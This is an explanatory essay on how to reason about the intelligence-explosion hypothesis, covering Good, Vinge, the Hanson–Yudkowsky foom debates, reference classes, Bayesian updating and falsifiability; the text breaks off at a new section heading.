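# How to reason about an intelligence explosion and other far-future claims that cannot yet be tested

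## The claim and why it is hard to test

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical speed-up in artificial intelligence (AI) progress, caused by AI systems improving AI, that would fit years of advances into months or less. Writers have discussed the possibility since the mid-twentieth century, often under the older and looser name "the singularity". Nobody has seen one happen, but governments and AI companies have to make decisions now that depend on how likely they think it is, so they need a way to reason about the claim before the outcome is known.

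### Good's argument and Vinge's

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper is about how brains store meaning, and Good guessed that the first machine to outdo people would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Later writers remember a much shorter part, in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He had told an IBM audience much the same in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959).

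Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably." People built the first machine, and it designs machines better than people do, so it can presumably produce a somewhat better successor. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the successor is or how long it takes to build. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, machines might overtake people and then go on improving at an unremarkable pace. An explosion therefore requires a further premise about the size and speed of the steps after the first.

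Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The superhuman intelligence might be a computer, a large network, a person closely joined to a machine, or a biologically enhanced person. His confidence rested largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, although he admitted that no one knew well how much computing power was needed. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of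 participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while other estimates held that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Vinge thought a change of regime would follow. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in making better minds. He called this change a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

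### Three claims that share a word

Vinge's essay makes three different claims, about a trend, a feedback loop and a limit on foresight. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and sorted most of the discussion into three groups. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already drawn the same division and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each school of thought.

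- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. The strong version is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can read off when a given invention will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
- A future that nobody can foresee. Minds smarter than ours will make the world stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that prediction becomes impossible, because anyone who could tell where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play at its level.
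- A feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the circle. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This is the premise that Good left out.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. For example, extending today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future stays predictable and that the new minds do not change the curve. The strong claim about foresight also seems overstated, because someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win.

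"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, a point at which a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that leads to such a point. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so speed would pass every finite value within four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. An enormous but finite speed-up would be enough to matter, yet Sandberg complained that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because of the word "singularity".

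Current debates center on the claim that AI could speed up its own development through a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The 22 authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the loop they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas new chips need years of manufacturing and construction. They also list factors that could slow the loop: the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, limits on computing power and data,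 tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs that last for months.

This definition is narrower than Good's and easier to check. It requires only systems good enough at AI research to change the pace of that research, not a machine that beats every person at everything. It also does not cover whether anyone can foresee what comes afterwards.

### What "untestable" can mean

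People who call the intelligence explosion untestable may have any of five complaints in mind, and they do not all hold.

The complaint that the claim fits every possible observation is true of a prediction with no date, which could always come true later. Vinge's prediction has a date, and fails if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen likewise set a limit of 100 years on Vinge's scenario before asking how probable it was. Chan and colleagues' version of the claim would also be wrong if AI systems took over all of AI research and progress then continued at its old speed.

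The claim is still partly vague. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that it is "tricky" to say precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion, and they explain part of the reason in their supplement. AI progress can mean doing the same tasks with less computing power, or doing tasks that no earlier system could do, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Two honest observers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether "years of advances" had just happened. Better definitions would fix this, so the problem is more in the wording than in the hypothesis.

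The claim is also hard to test because its outcome may be far off. In 1965 it lay decades away, and a reader could reasonably set the question aside. That objection is weaker now. Chan and colleagues write that even full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously", and Vinge's window closes in four years. They may be wrong, and the outcome may be as remote as it ever was, but its timing is now in dispute.

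The complaint about base rates is stronger. An insurer can price a house fire because houses burn every year, but no one has a record of past intelligence explosions. The nearest substitutes are loose analogies. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. On that reading, the world has seen two great accelerations and could see a third. Two cases are a very small sample, and a sceptic would deny that they belong in the same class as an AI-driven speed-up.

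It is also hard to grade the forecasters. Good's prediction can in principle be graded, because the period he named has ended. But he said only "more probable than not". Someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect 45 in 100 of them not to happen, so one miss is weak evidence of bad judgement. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be measured only over many forecasts, and an event that happens at most once provides one result per person. If the forecast looks a century ahead, the forecaster will die before that result is known.

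The last complaint, that acting on a forecast changes the outcome, applies fully here. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider limits on how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period and ways to pause particular AI research workloads. If governments adopted these measures and no explosion followed, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the measures had worked. Vinge would have found this worry misplaced, because he thought automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. If he was right, the policies would do less to prevent an explosion, and the forecast would be easier to test. Stating the claim conditionally, as what would happen if companies automated AI research and nobody restrained them, partly avoids the problem. A successful policy would not refute the conditional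 forecast, but only an unrestrained case would test it directly.

The claim is hard to test because there is no base rate, there is only one trial, and the forecast itself affects the outcome. Evidence can still count for or against the claim beforehand.

### What observers could see

Hutter raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone observing it. He imagined a society of software minds living in a virtual world and asked what its members ("insiders") and ordinary humans watching from the physical world ("outsiders") would notice.

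If the software society turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, it soon runs too fast for outsiders to follow. They can record its activity and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind, until the recording equipment can't keep up. Even a perfect record might not help, because a society under pressure to save memory compresses its information, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. If the society instead expands by converting more and more matter into computers, outsiders would certainly notice, because they would be losing resources to it.

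Insiders might notice even less. If extra computing power speeds up every mind in the virtual world and its surroundings by the same factor, life inside feels unchanged and only the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power goes into adding inhabitants, no individual becomes smarter. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, for example, faster computers could not improve on perfect play.

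His argument concerns a very late stage and is weaker when applied to the beginning. He grants that outsiders would see thinking speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise, to a certain point. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense would begin well before that point. They propose to detect its onset from measures such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Outsiders at this stage face a more ordinary obstacle than noise. AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen before anyone outside learned of it.

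### Credence, odds and the weight of evidence

A claim that nobody can yet settle calls for degrees of belief. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes's rule, which connects them, is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

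posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence in an intelligence explosion, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 19, so their credence rises to 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%.

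Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose 100 possible worlds fit what the person knows, and an explosion is coming in 5 of them. The evidence appears in 80% of those 5 worlds, which is 4, and in 20% of the other 95, which is 19. Once she sees the evidence, 23 worlds remain, and an explosion is coming in 4 of them. If she had looked and not found it, 1 world with an explosion and 76 without would remain, and her credence would have dropped to about 1.3%. A test that can raise a credence must also be able to lower it. If a claim fits every observation equally well, its likelihood ratio is always 1, so no observation can change her credence in it.

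The answer depends heavily on the prior. Evidence that moves a person from 50% to 80% will not move someone who began at zero. Good was a Bayesian, and according to Gizmodo he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could still change his mind.

Evidence can also be decisive about things nobody can observe. One of Nielsen's readers objected that putting probabilities on poorly understood events would give respectable odds to any "tea-cups in the sky". Nielsen replied with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, this one orbiting Saturn. No telescope will find it, but its probability is tiny because people know a good deal about how a teapot could get there. Only a handful of space missions could have carried it, and engineers control a spacecraft's weight so tightly that they would have noticed a teapot.

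Vinge offered a test of this indirect kind for his own claim. If no singularity was coming, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design. In 2012 Hutter described the doubling of computing power as a trend that had held for fifty years. This supports Vinge's claim only slightly. Chips could easily have kept improving even if machines never learn to improve themselves, so the likelihood ratio is only a little above 1.

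## The early debates, 1998 to 2010

Five years after Vinge presented his essay, Robin Hanson tried to get detailed criticism of it. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for anyone to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, including I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen accepted, but those three did not. Each commenter could write up to 1,500 words, according to Hanson's announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Vinge replied to all thirteen. Then, from 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, which was used by transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.

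### Whether anyone can predict a posthuman future

These critics objected to Vinge's claim that nobody can know what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives. They mostly did not argue that machines would never match human minds, an objection he was used to hearing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three ideas in Vinge's essay: progress becomes extremely fast, greater-than-human intelligence appears, and nobody can predict anything beyond that point. He thought the first two could be true and the third false. If the third were true, nobody would have a reason to steer toward a good outcome, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect the world after the singularity. Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. He expected superintelligent machines to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many of them competed, economic reasoning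 would explain part of their behavior. Because people will build the first ones, a forecaster who knew the builders' values could guess what the machines would eventually make from the matter within their reach.

That last prediction is Bostrom's most informative and also his least certain, because it holds only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake, but he had no estimate of how likely that was.

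Michael Nielsen, who also wrote one of the thirteen comments, thought Vinge was asking too much of a prediction. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but informed people gave Clinton a much higher probability. Forecasting a world run by machines is the same kind of task, with more uncertainty, and physics already narrows the possibilities. For example, if relativity is right, no machine will send signals faster than light, however intelligent it is.

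Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the analogy that made Vinge's claim attractive, that posthumans will be to people as people are to insects. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people proves little. He proposed a fairer test, which is whether the crude model of the world in an insect's instincts handles humans as well as it handles everything else. It often does. Butterflies flee large animals, which protects them from collectors, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without following their thoughts.

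Most of Finney's examples are successful predictions, though. Butterflies have no instincts about plows or insecticide, which kill far more of them than collectors do. A creature can predict some of what a much more capable being does and still miss the part that matters most.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against his critics here. He still leaned toward the strong claim, but he defended a milder one and reduced his whole position to two statements:

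1. Superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years.
2. Its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

These two claims are much easier to defend than the essay because they commit Vinge to so little. The first requires only plausibility, and the second is a comparison that doesn't specify the size of the difference. Neither covers how fast anything happens after superhuman intelligence appears.

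Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" to the list. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but now it seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were not part of the concept, and he would not elaborate on or defend them.

Hanson had organized the discussion to avoid this problem. Whenever someone criticized one route to a singularity, another participant brought up a different one, such as nanotechnology, quantum computers or copying human brains into software, so no single view got enough criticism for the discussion to make progress. Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that he was interested in an event that would happen to Earth, and that Vinge had merely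 noticed it. If Vinge was too busy to defend the idea, he said, someone else's analysis should count as well.

Both had a point. A singularity could arrive by a route that Vinge never described, so refuting Vinge would not settle the matter. But if supporters can change the route each time a critic finds a flaw, no flaw need ever lower their confidence. They can avoid this by giving each route its own probability and lowering that probability when an objection succeeds, even if the objection doesn't affect the other routes.

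### What Vinge was willing to say about the signs

Vinge also made some riskier statements outside his two-line summary. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) ranked possible futures by likelihood, an exercise he called "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence, which he expected to emerge from large networks of small computing devices. He ranked second a future with no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He ranked slower routes, such as the gradual enhancement of human intelligence, below these two.

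Vinge also described the second future well enough for someone to recognize it. In that future, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement adds only six times that amount. Spectacular software failures would be only a weak sign of this future, because Vinge expected some of them on the way to a singularity too. He suggested watching how programmers worked. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

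The change came roughly on Vinge's schedule, in the early 2010s, when neural networks, which are trained on examples instead of programmed with explicit rules, became the leading method for image and speech recognition. This is better evidence than the hardware trend in his original essay, because he had named an outcome that would have counted against him. It mainly counts against the future in which software must always be engineered by hand, and is much weaker evidence for a hard takeoff, since trained systems could also improve slowly.

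### Hanson's demand for an analysis of timing

Hanson thought the dispute was mainly about timing. In his post *Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he granted that if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for a billion years, they may well build superhuman machines and live in a world that people today would find very hard to picture. He expected most thoughtful people to agree. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

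Vinge supported this by comparing human thought with natural selection. Hanson restated the comparison as a rule that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he found two problems with it. First, progress accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years even though brains ran at the same speed. Second, the rate of economic growth hardly changed in the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total brainpower for the effect to show, and that they would dominate the total within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then, if computing power kept growing at its present rate, the economy might double every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

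Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, raise money and work with slow organizations, so he expected a surge in progress instead of a sudden break. Alexander Chislenko suspected that people were choosing the wrong trends to extrapolate. They had marveled at population growth until it slowed, then at energy use, then at the expansion into space, and now at computer speed. He had used the same method to calculate how soon his son would reach the size of a giraffe. Vinge conceded that people do this, but he singled out computing power because, unlike energy use, it has a plausible causal link to superhuman intelligence.

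Yudkowsky was the one participant willing to defend explosive growth at length, so Hanson pressed him hardest, mostly in a thread called *Human AI to superhuman*. Yudkowsky's scenario involved a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design. When Hanson asked where his conclusions came from, if not from comparison with other kinds of growth in intelligence, Yudkowsky said that he had designed the seed AI and was explaining how he thought it would work. Hanson then listed possible comparisons, including evolution, economic growth, human learning, the growth of cities and advances in computer hardware, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. He considered reasoning by analogy worthless, even when it favored his side. He hypothesized that an intelligence about five times human level would very quickly reach billions of times human level, and said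 that only people with technical knowledge could appreciate the reasons.

Hanson said he had the technical background, and asked what "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" meant. He also didn't know what a billion times human power was supposed to measure, since machines already beat people by such margins at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn and timing by the rate of economic growth, and invited Yudkowsky to propose something better.

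The most technical argument Hanson could find on Yudkowsky's web pages was the doubling argument that Hutter quotes, in which computers take over the research that makes them faster. Its central assumption is that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the brainpower available. Hanson objected that if everyone's brainpower counts, the doubling time should have fallen by two-thirds as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If only the brainpower in chip research counts, hiring twice as many chip researchers next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback and not as a technical argument. A week later he dismissed a growth equation from the same discussion as "just as worthless".

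He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He never got such a project, so the forecast has not been tested. He supported it mostly with his confidence in his own understanding of AI. Hanson called such material "suggestive prose".

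Hanson won this exchange in the narrow sense that Yudkowsky never supplied the analysis Hanson asked for. Hanson's case for using world economic growth as the measure was weaker. Yudkowsky said he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth, and a sudden advance inside one laboratory would not appear in growth statistics until well after it had happened.

The longest-lasting disagreement in the thread was over whether a few insights accounted for most progress in AI. Yudkowsky saw the field's history as a few great breakthroughs among many failures. Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, someone could write them down on one short page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Yudkowsky had cited the program EURISKO as a breakthrough, but Hanson pointed out that its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from it that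 progress now depended on collecting a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense. Hanson added that human history contains sharp changes in the rate of growth but no sudden jumps in level. He wrote that this history supports the idea that growth will speed up again, but not "AI gods in a few weeks".

### The outside view: Hanson's growth modes

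Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Their posts from that year make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean a sudden leap in the ability of one AI system.

By now they called their two methods the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out, and the inside view, which means predicting from the causes at work in the particular case. A student estimating when she will finish her thesis can take the inside view by listing the chapters left and adding up the weeks, or the outside view by asking how long earlier students took. The outside view is usually more accurate for theses, because students leave out the troubles they can't foresee, while the record of earlier students includes them.

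Hanson's outside view came from the economic doubling times that Hutter cites: 250,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. The first figure is a rough deduction from population growth. *Economics Of The Singularity*, where Hanson presented his case in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, gives about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and 4 million people at the start of farming. That 400-fold rise is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 250,000 years on average.

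He then assumed that the next change would resemble the last two. Growth had sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If it sped up by a similar factor again, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month" (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months, so his published doubling times are shorter than his own factors imply.

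The date of the change comes from a different regularity. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) found that each mode enlarged the world economy by a factor of a few hundred before the next one took over. If the industrial mode lasts for eight or nine doublings, as foraging did, and each takes fifteen years, it will last about 130 years in total. Hanson counted it as about a century old in 1998, which would put its end around 2030.

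Hanson's own forecasts were looser and changed over time. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a new mode within fifty years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. An abstract from the same month, in his list of non-academic publications, uses a model of investment instead and puts the change roughly a century and a half away. The paper of 2000 "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Later, in *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the economy to switch within a century or so, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. The longest doubling time in these forecasts is hundreds of times the shortest, because an outside view based on two past transitions leaves that much room for the modeler's choices.

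Growth may not have had separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth*, a later blog post, lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0: 1,000 years, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth accelerated almost continuously, and Hanson's industrial revolution was part of that longer acceleration. The acceleration then stopped, with the doubling that ended in 1995 taking twenty years and the next one taking longer. These figures also weaken the case for the date of 2030, because output doubled only about five times in the century or so after 1900, which would leave the industrial mode several doublings still to go. The records may be too poor to settle the matter. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, someone who had built a statistical model of long-run growth doubted that advanced mathematics gave more insight into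 such bad data than verbal debate did.

Hanson also had a mechanism in mind, in which growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy lets more people try new ones. A new growth mode begins when something shifts the balance between these two effects, and he thought the most likely candidate was software that copies individual human brains. Cheap copies of skilled workers would then speed up the whole economy.

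### The inside view: Yudkowsky on the causes of optimization

Yudkowsky began with the processes that produced the growth in Hanson's graph. He used "optimization" to mean a search that finds the rare good designs among many bad ones. Natural selection does this blindly and took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains. Brains search far faster because they can foresee results. But people could not redesign their own brains. Writing, science and money gave them more to think with, but foragers, farmers and factory owners all had about the same brains. Every doubling time in Hanson's record therefore comes from a world in which the brain was fixed.

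An AI that can rewrite its own program removes this constraint, because each improvement also improves the system that looks for the next one. Yudkowsky argued that this loop is unlikely to produce steady growth at a pace comfortable for humans. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, progress stalls; otherwise, it accelerates rapidly. Only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce steady growth, and he saw no reason to expect the actual returns to fall within it. As evidence against a stall, he cited human evolution, in which a few million years of ordinary natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one, with no sign that each step took far longer than the one before. He expected a single AI system to pull far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks or hours, not years or decades.

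Yudkowsky called this reasoning a "weak inside view". A strong inside view would give exact dates and quantities, as the student does when she adds up her weeks, and he agreed that people are bad at that. The weak version gives only the general character of what will happen, and he recommended it when a case has different causes from all earlier ones. This answers part of Hanson's 1998 complaint by explaining why Yudkowsky had no timetable. But "weeks or hours" is a quantity, and a weak inside view, as he defined it, can't support one.

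Hanson objected that anyone can invent a plausible set of concepts for the future. He trusted only concepts that had already proved useful on many cases with good data, as those of growth economics had, and Yudkowsky's ideas about optimization and recursion had no such record. He found it hardest to believe that the explosion would be local, with one small team getting far ahead of everyone else. Such leads are rare because innovations mostly come in small pieces that rivals buy, copy or trade for. In *When Is “Soon”?* he contrasted this local "foom" with a speed-up of civilization as a whole, in which 300 years might bring as much change as the past 100,000. He argued that people in a general speed-up could handle conflicts between generations much as their ancestors did, because they would all accelerate together.

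In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later supported his doubts about extrapolation with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning to governments in the 1970s about relying on statistical patterns. In the data of the time, higher inflation went with lower unemployment. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation, and the pattern would break down. Past patterns continue only while the conditions that caused them remain. If human researchers of roughly constant ability produced the past growth of technology, that growth is a poor guide to what happens when machines of increasing ability take over the research.

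This is a good reason to distrust a straight extension of the present trend. It is a weaker objection to Hanson, who never assumed that the trend would continue. Farming and industry each changed the causes of growth, and he was asking how large such changes tend to be. The critique also does not show whether a forecast is too high or too low, because growth could be slower or faster than Hanson expected once the old pattern fails.

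By 2013 Yudkowsky had also moved toward what Hanson had asked of him in 1998. He had accepted no analogies then, but now he discussed the implications of hominid evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. He proposed that each side write down its assumptions about the returns on investment in intelligence and say which assumptions it believed the historical record had refuted.

### Which past cases belong with this one

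In January 2010 the debate over method reached LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky had founded for people interested in rationality. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a user called taw used the outside view to argue against beliefs popular on the site. Taw wrote that the singularity belongs with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky answered a month later in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He argued that the outside view works for predicting when people will finish their theses or Christmas shopping because each new case has the same causes as the old ones, but that when people disagree about which old cases are relevant, announcing a reference class merely ends the conversation.

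The choice matters a great deal, as a comparison of the main candidates makes clear.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Very many cases and, by taw's count, no successes | A probability near zero |
| Technologies that people forecast before anyone could build them | Some arrived, often late, and others never did | A middling probability, with no information about speed |
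| Changes of growth mode, counted by the calendar | Two in about 10,000 years | About 2% per century |
| Changes of growth mode, counted by economic growth | One after each expansion of a few hundredfold | A good chance this century |

The last two rows use the same two events. If we count in years, a new growth mode is very unlikely in any given century. Hanson instead counted doublings of the economy, and by that measure a new mode may be nearly due, because the economy now grows as much in a few decades as it once did in thousands of years. So people who agree on the reference class can still disagree about the probability by a factor of ten or more.

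The class of failed prophecies is also flawed, because its perfect record of failure depends partly on how people assemble it. People later classify correct forecasts of a transformed world, such as the few made about nuclear weapons before 1945, as physics rather than prophecy. The class is still informative for someone whose only evidence is that enthusiasts believe in a singularity, because enthusiasts have believed in many new worlds that never came. It becomes less relevant once that person has examined an argument about how AI research works, since most prophets offered no comparable argument. The broader charge that belief in a singularity is religious is more about the believers than about the claim itself.

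Philosophers have known for more than a century that it is hard to choose the right class, a difficulty they call the reference class problem. The usual advice is to take the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. For an intelligence explosion the narrowest class is empty, and each way of widening it leads to a different row of the table. Yudkowsky's rule was to compare only cases with the same causes, but he and Hanson disagreed about the causes. Hanson's rule was to prefer categories that have worked well on other questions. This helps exclude categories invented for the occasion, but it doesn't help in choosing between two that both have good records. Someone could also average over the classes, but people would then disagree about how much weight each deserves, for the same reasons they disagreed about which class to use.

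There is no rule for choosing a single reference class, so a forecaster who reports the result from only one leaves out most of the uncertainty. The dispute did produce a usable check, which is that anyone whose credence depends heavily on the reference class should say which one they used and what credence the others would have given.

### Scoring the claims of 2008

Several of the secondary claims from 2008 have since become testable. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games and within three days was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a fairly simple design had made accumulated human knowledge of the game unnecessary. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a general intelligence might still need many different tools.

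*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), gives a fuller assessment of the predictions made in the debate. Yudkowsky did better in expecting AI to come before copied brains, and on Cyc, the hand-written database that Hanson had praised in 1998 and 2008 and that learning systems have since far surpassed. Hanson did better on how easily AI projects can borrow from one another and on how much computing power and human knowledge matter compared with a clever design. Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that the resources of 1996 were already enough for a singularity, but the language models that followed needed enormous amounts of computing and a large part of everything people have ever written. Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead, while allowing that other weightings would give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

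The language models also show how hard such scoring is, because each man was partly right and a judge can favor either one by choosing which part of his prediction to emphasize. Hanson was right that a capable system would need an immense number of small pieces of knowledge, but he backed a project whose staff typed them in by hand. Yudkowsky expected a general learning method to beat hand-written knowledge, and it did, though it needed far more human material than he had suggested.

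These were side claims. Someone could be wrong about Cyc and right about what happens when machines take over AI research, so a narrow lead on the side claims should shift a reader's credence in an intelligence explosion only a little. The main forecasts are still open. Hanson's 1998 forecast allowed about fifty years for a new growth mode, so it can't fail before 2048, and his later versions run to the end of the century or beyond. Yudkowsky's forecast has no date. It applies once an AI system can redesign itself without human help, and it fails if such a system then takes years to pull away from its rivals, or never does. The two men also still have no agreed measure of how quickly improvements in AI become harder to find, and that rate would determine whether self-improvement peters out or keeps accelerating.

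## Evidence before the outcome is known

The main forecasts that Hanson and Yudkowsky made won't be settled for years. Someone who has to decide now what to believe about 2050 can still ask what she should expect to see today if a forecast is true, and how that would differ if it were false.

### What a claim has to rule out

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some observation people could in principle make. In 2007 Yudkowsky applied a similar standard to ordinary beliefs in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. He told readers to ask what each belief leads them to expect and, better still, what could not happen if it were true. He called a belief that permits any experience "floating", because it connects only to other beliefs. His example was phlogiston, a substance people once thought caused fire. He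 wrote that they used it to explain fires afterwards but never to predict anything.

This is a little unfair to the chemists, because phlogiston theory did rule something out. If burning releases a substance, burnt things should weigh less, yet metals gain weight when they burn. The theory started to become untestable only when some of its defenders replied that phlogiston must have negative weight. Whether a claim is testable depends partly on what its supporters do when a test goes against it, as Hanson found in 1998 when people kept switching from one proposed route to the singularity to another.

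A belief about something nobody observes can still meet Yudkowsky's standard. Nobody sees the acceleration due to gravity, but someone who knows its value can drop a bowling ball from a 120-meter building and expect to hear the crash about five seconds later. To predict the sound, they also need a belief about the building's height.

A claim about 2050 is falsifiable because it has a date, as Vinge's did, but it can't be tested until then. To get a prediction that can be checked now, a supporter has to add an account of what would cause the outcome. If that cause is AI systems doing AI research, then ten years in which those systems got no better at research would count against the claim.

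Ten years of stalled AI progress wouldn't refute the prediction of an intelligence explosion, because progress could resume in year eleven. A forecast such as "a 10% chance by 2050" is even harder to refute, since it is compatible with both outcomes. Most claims about the far future therefore can't be held to a standard of strict falsification. We can realistically require that some possible observations be less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so that making them would lower a person's credence by Bayes's rule. Popper would have rejected this substitute, because he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable.

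### The objection from future knowledge

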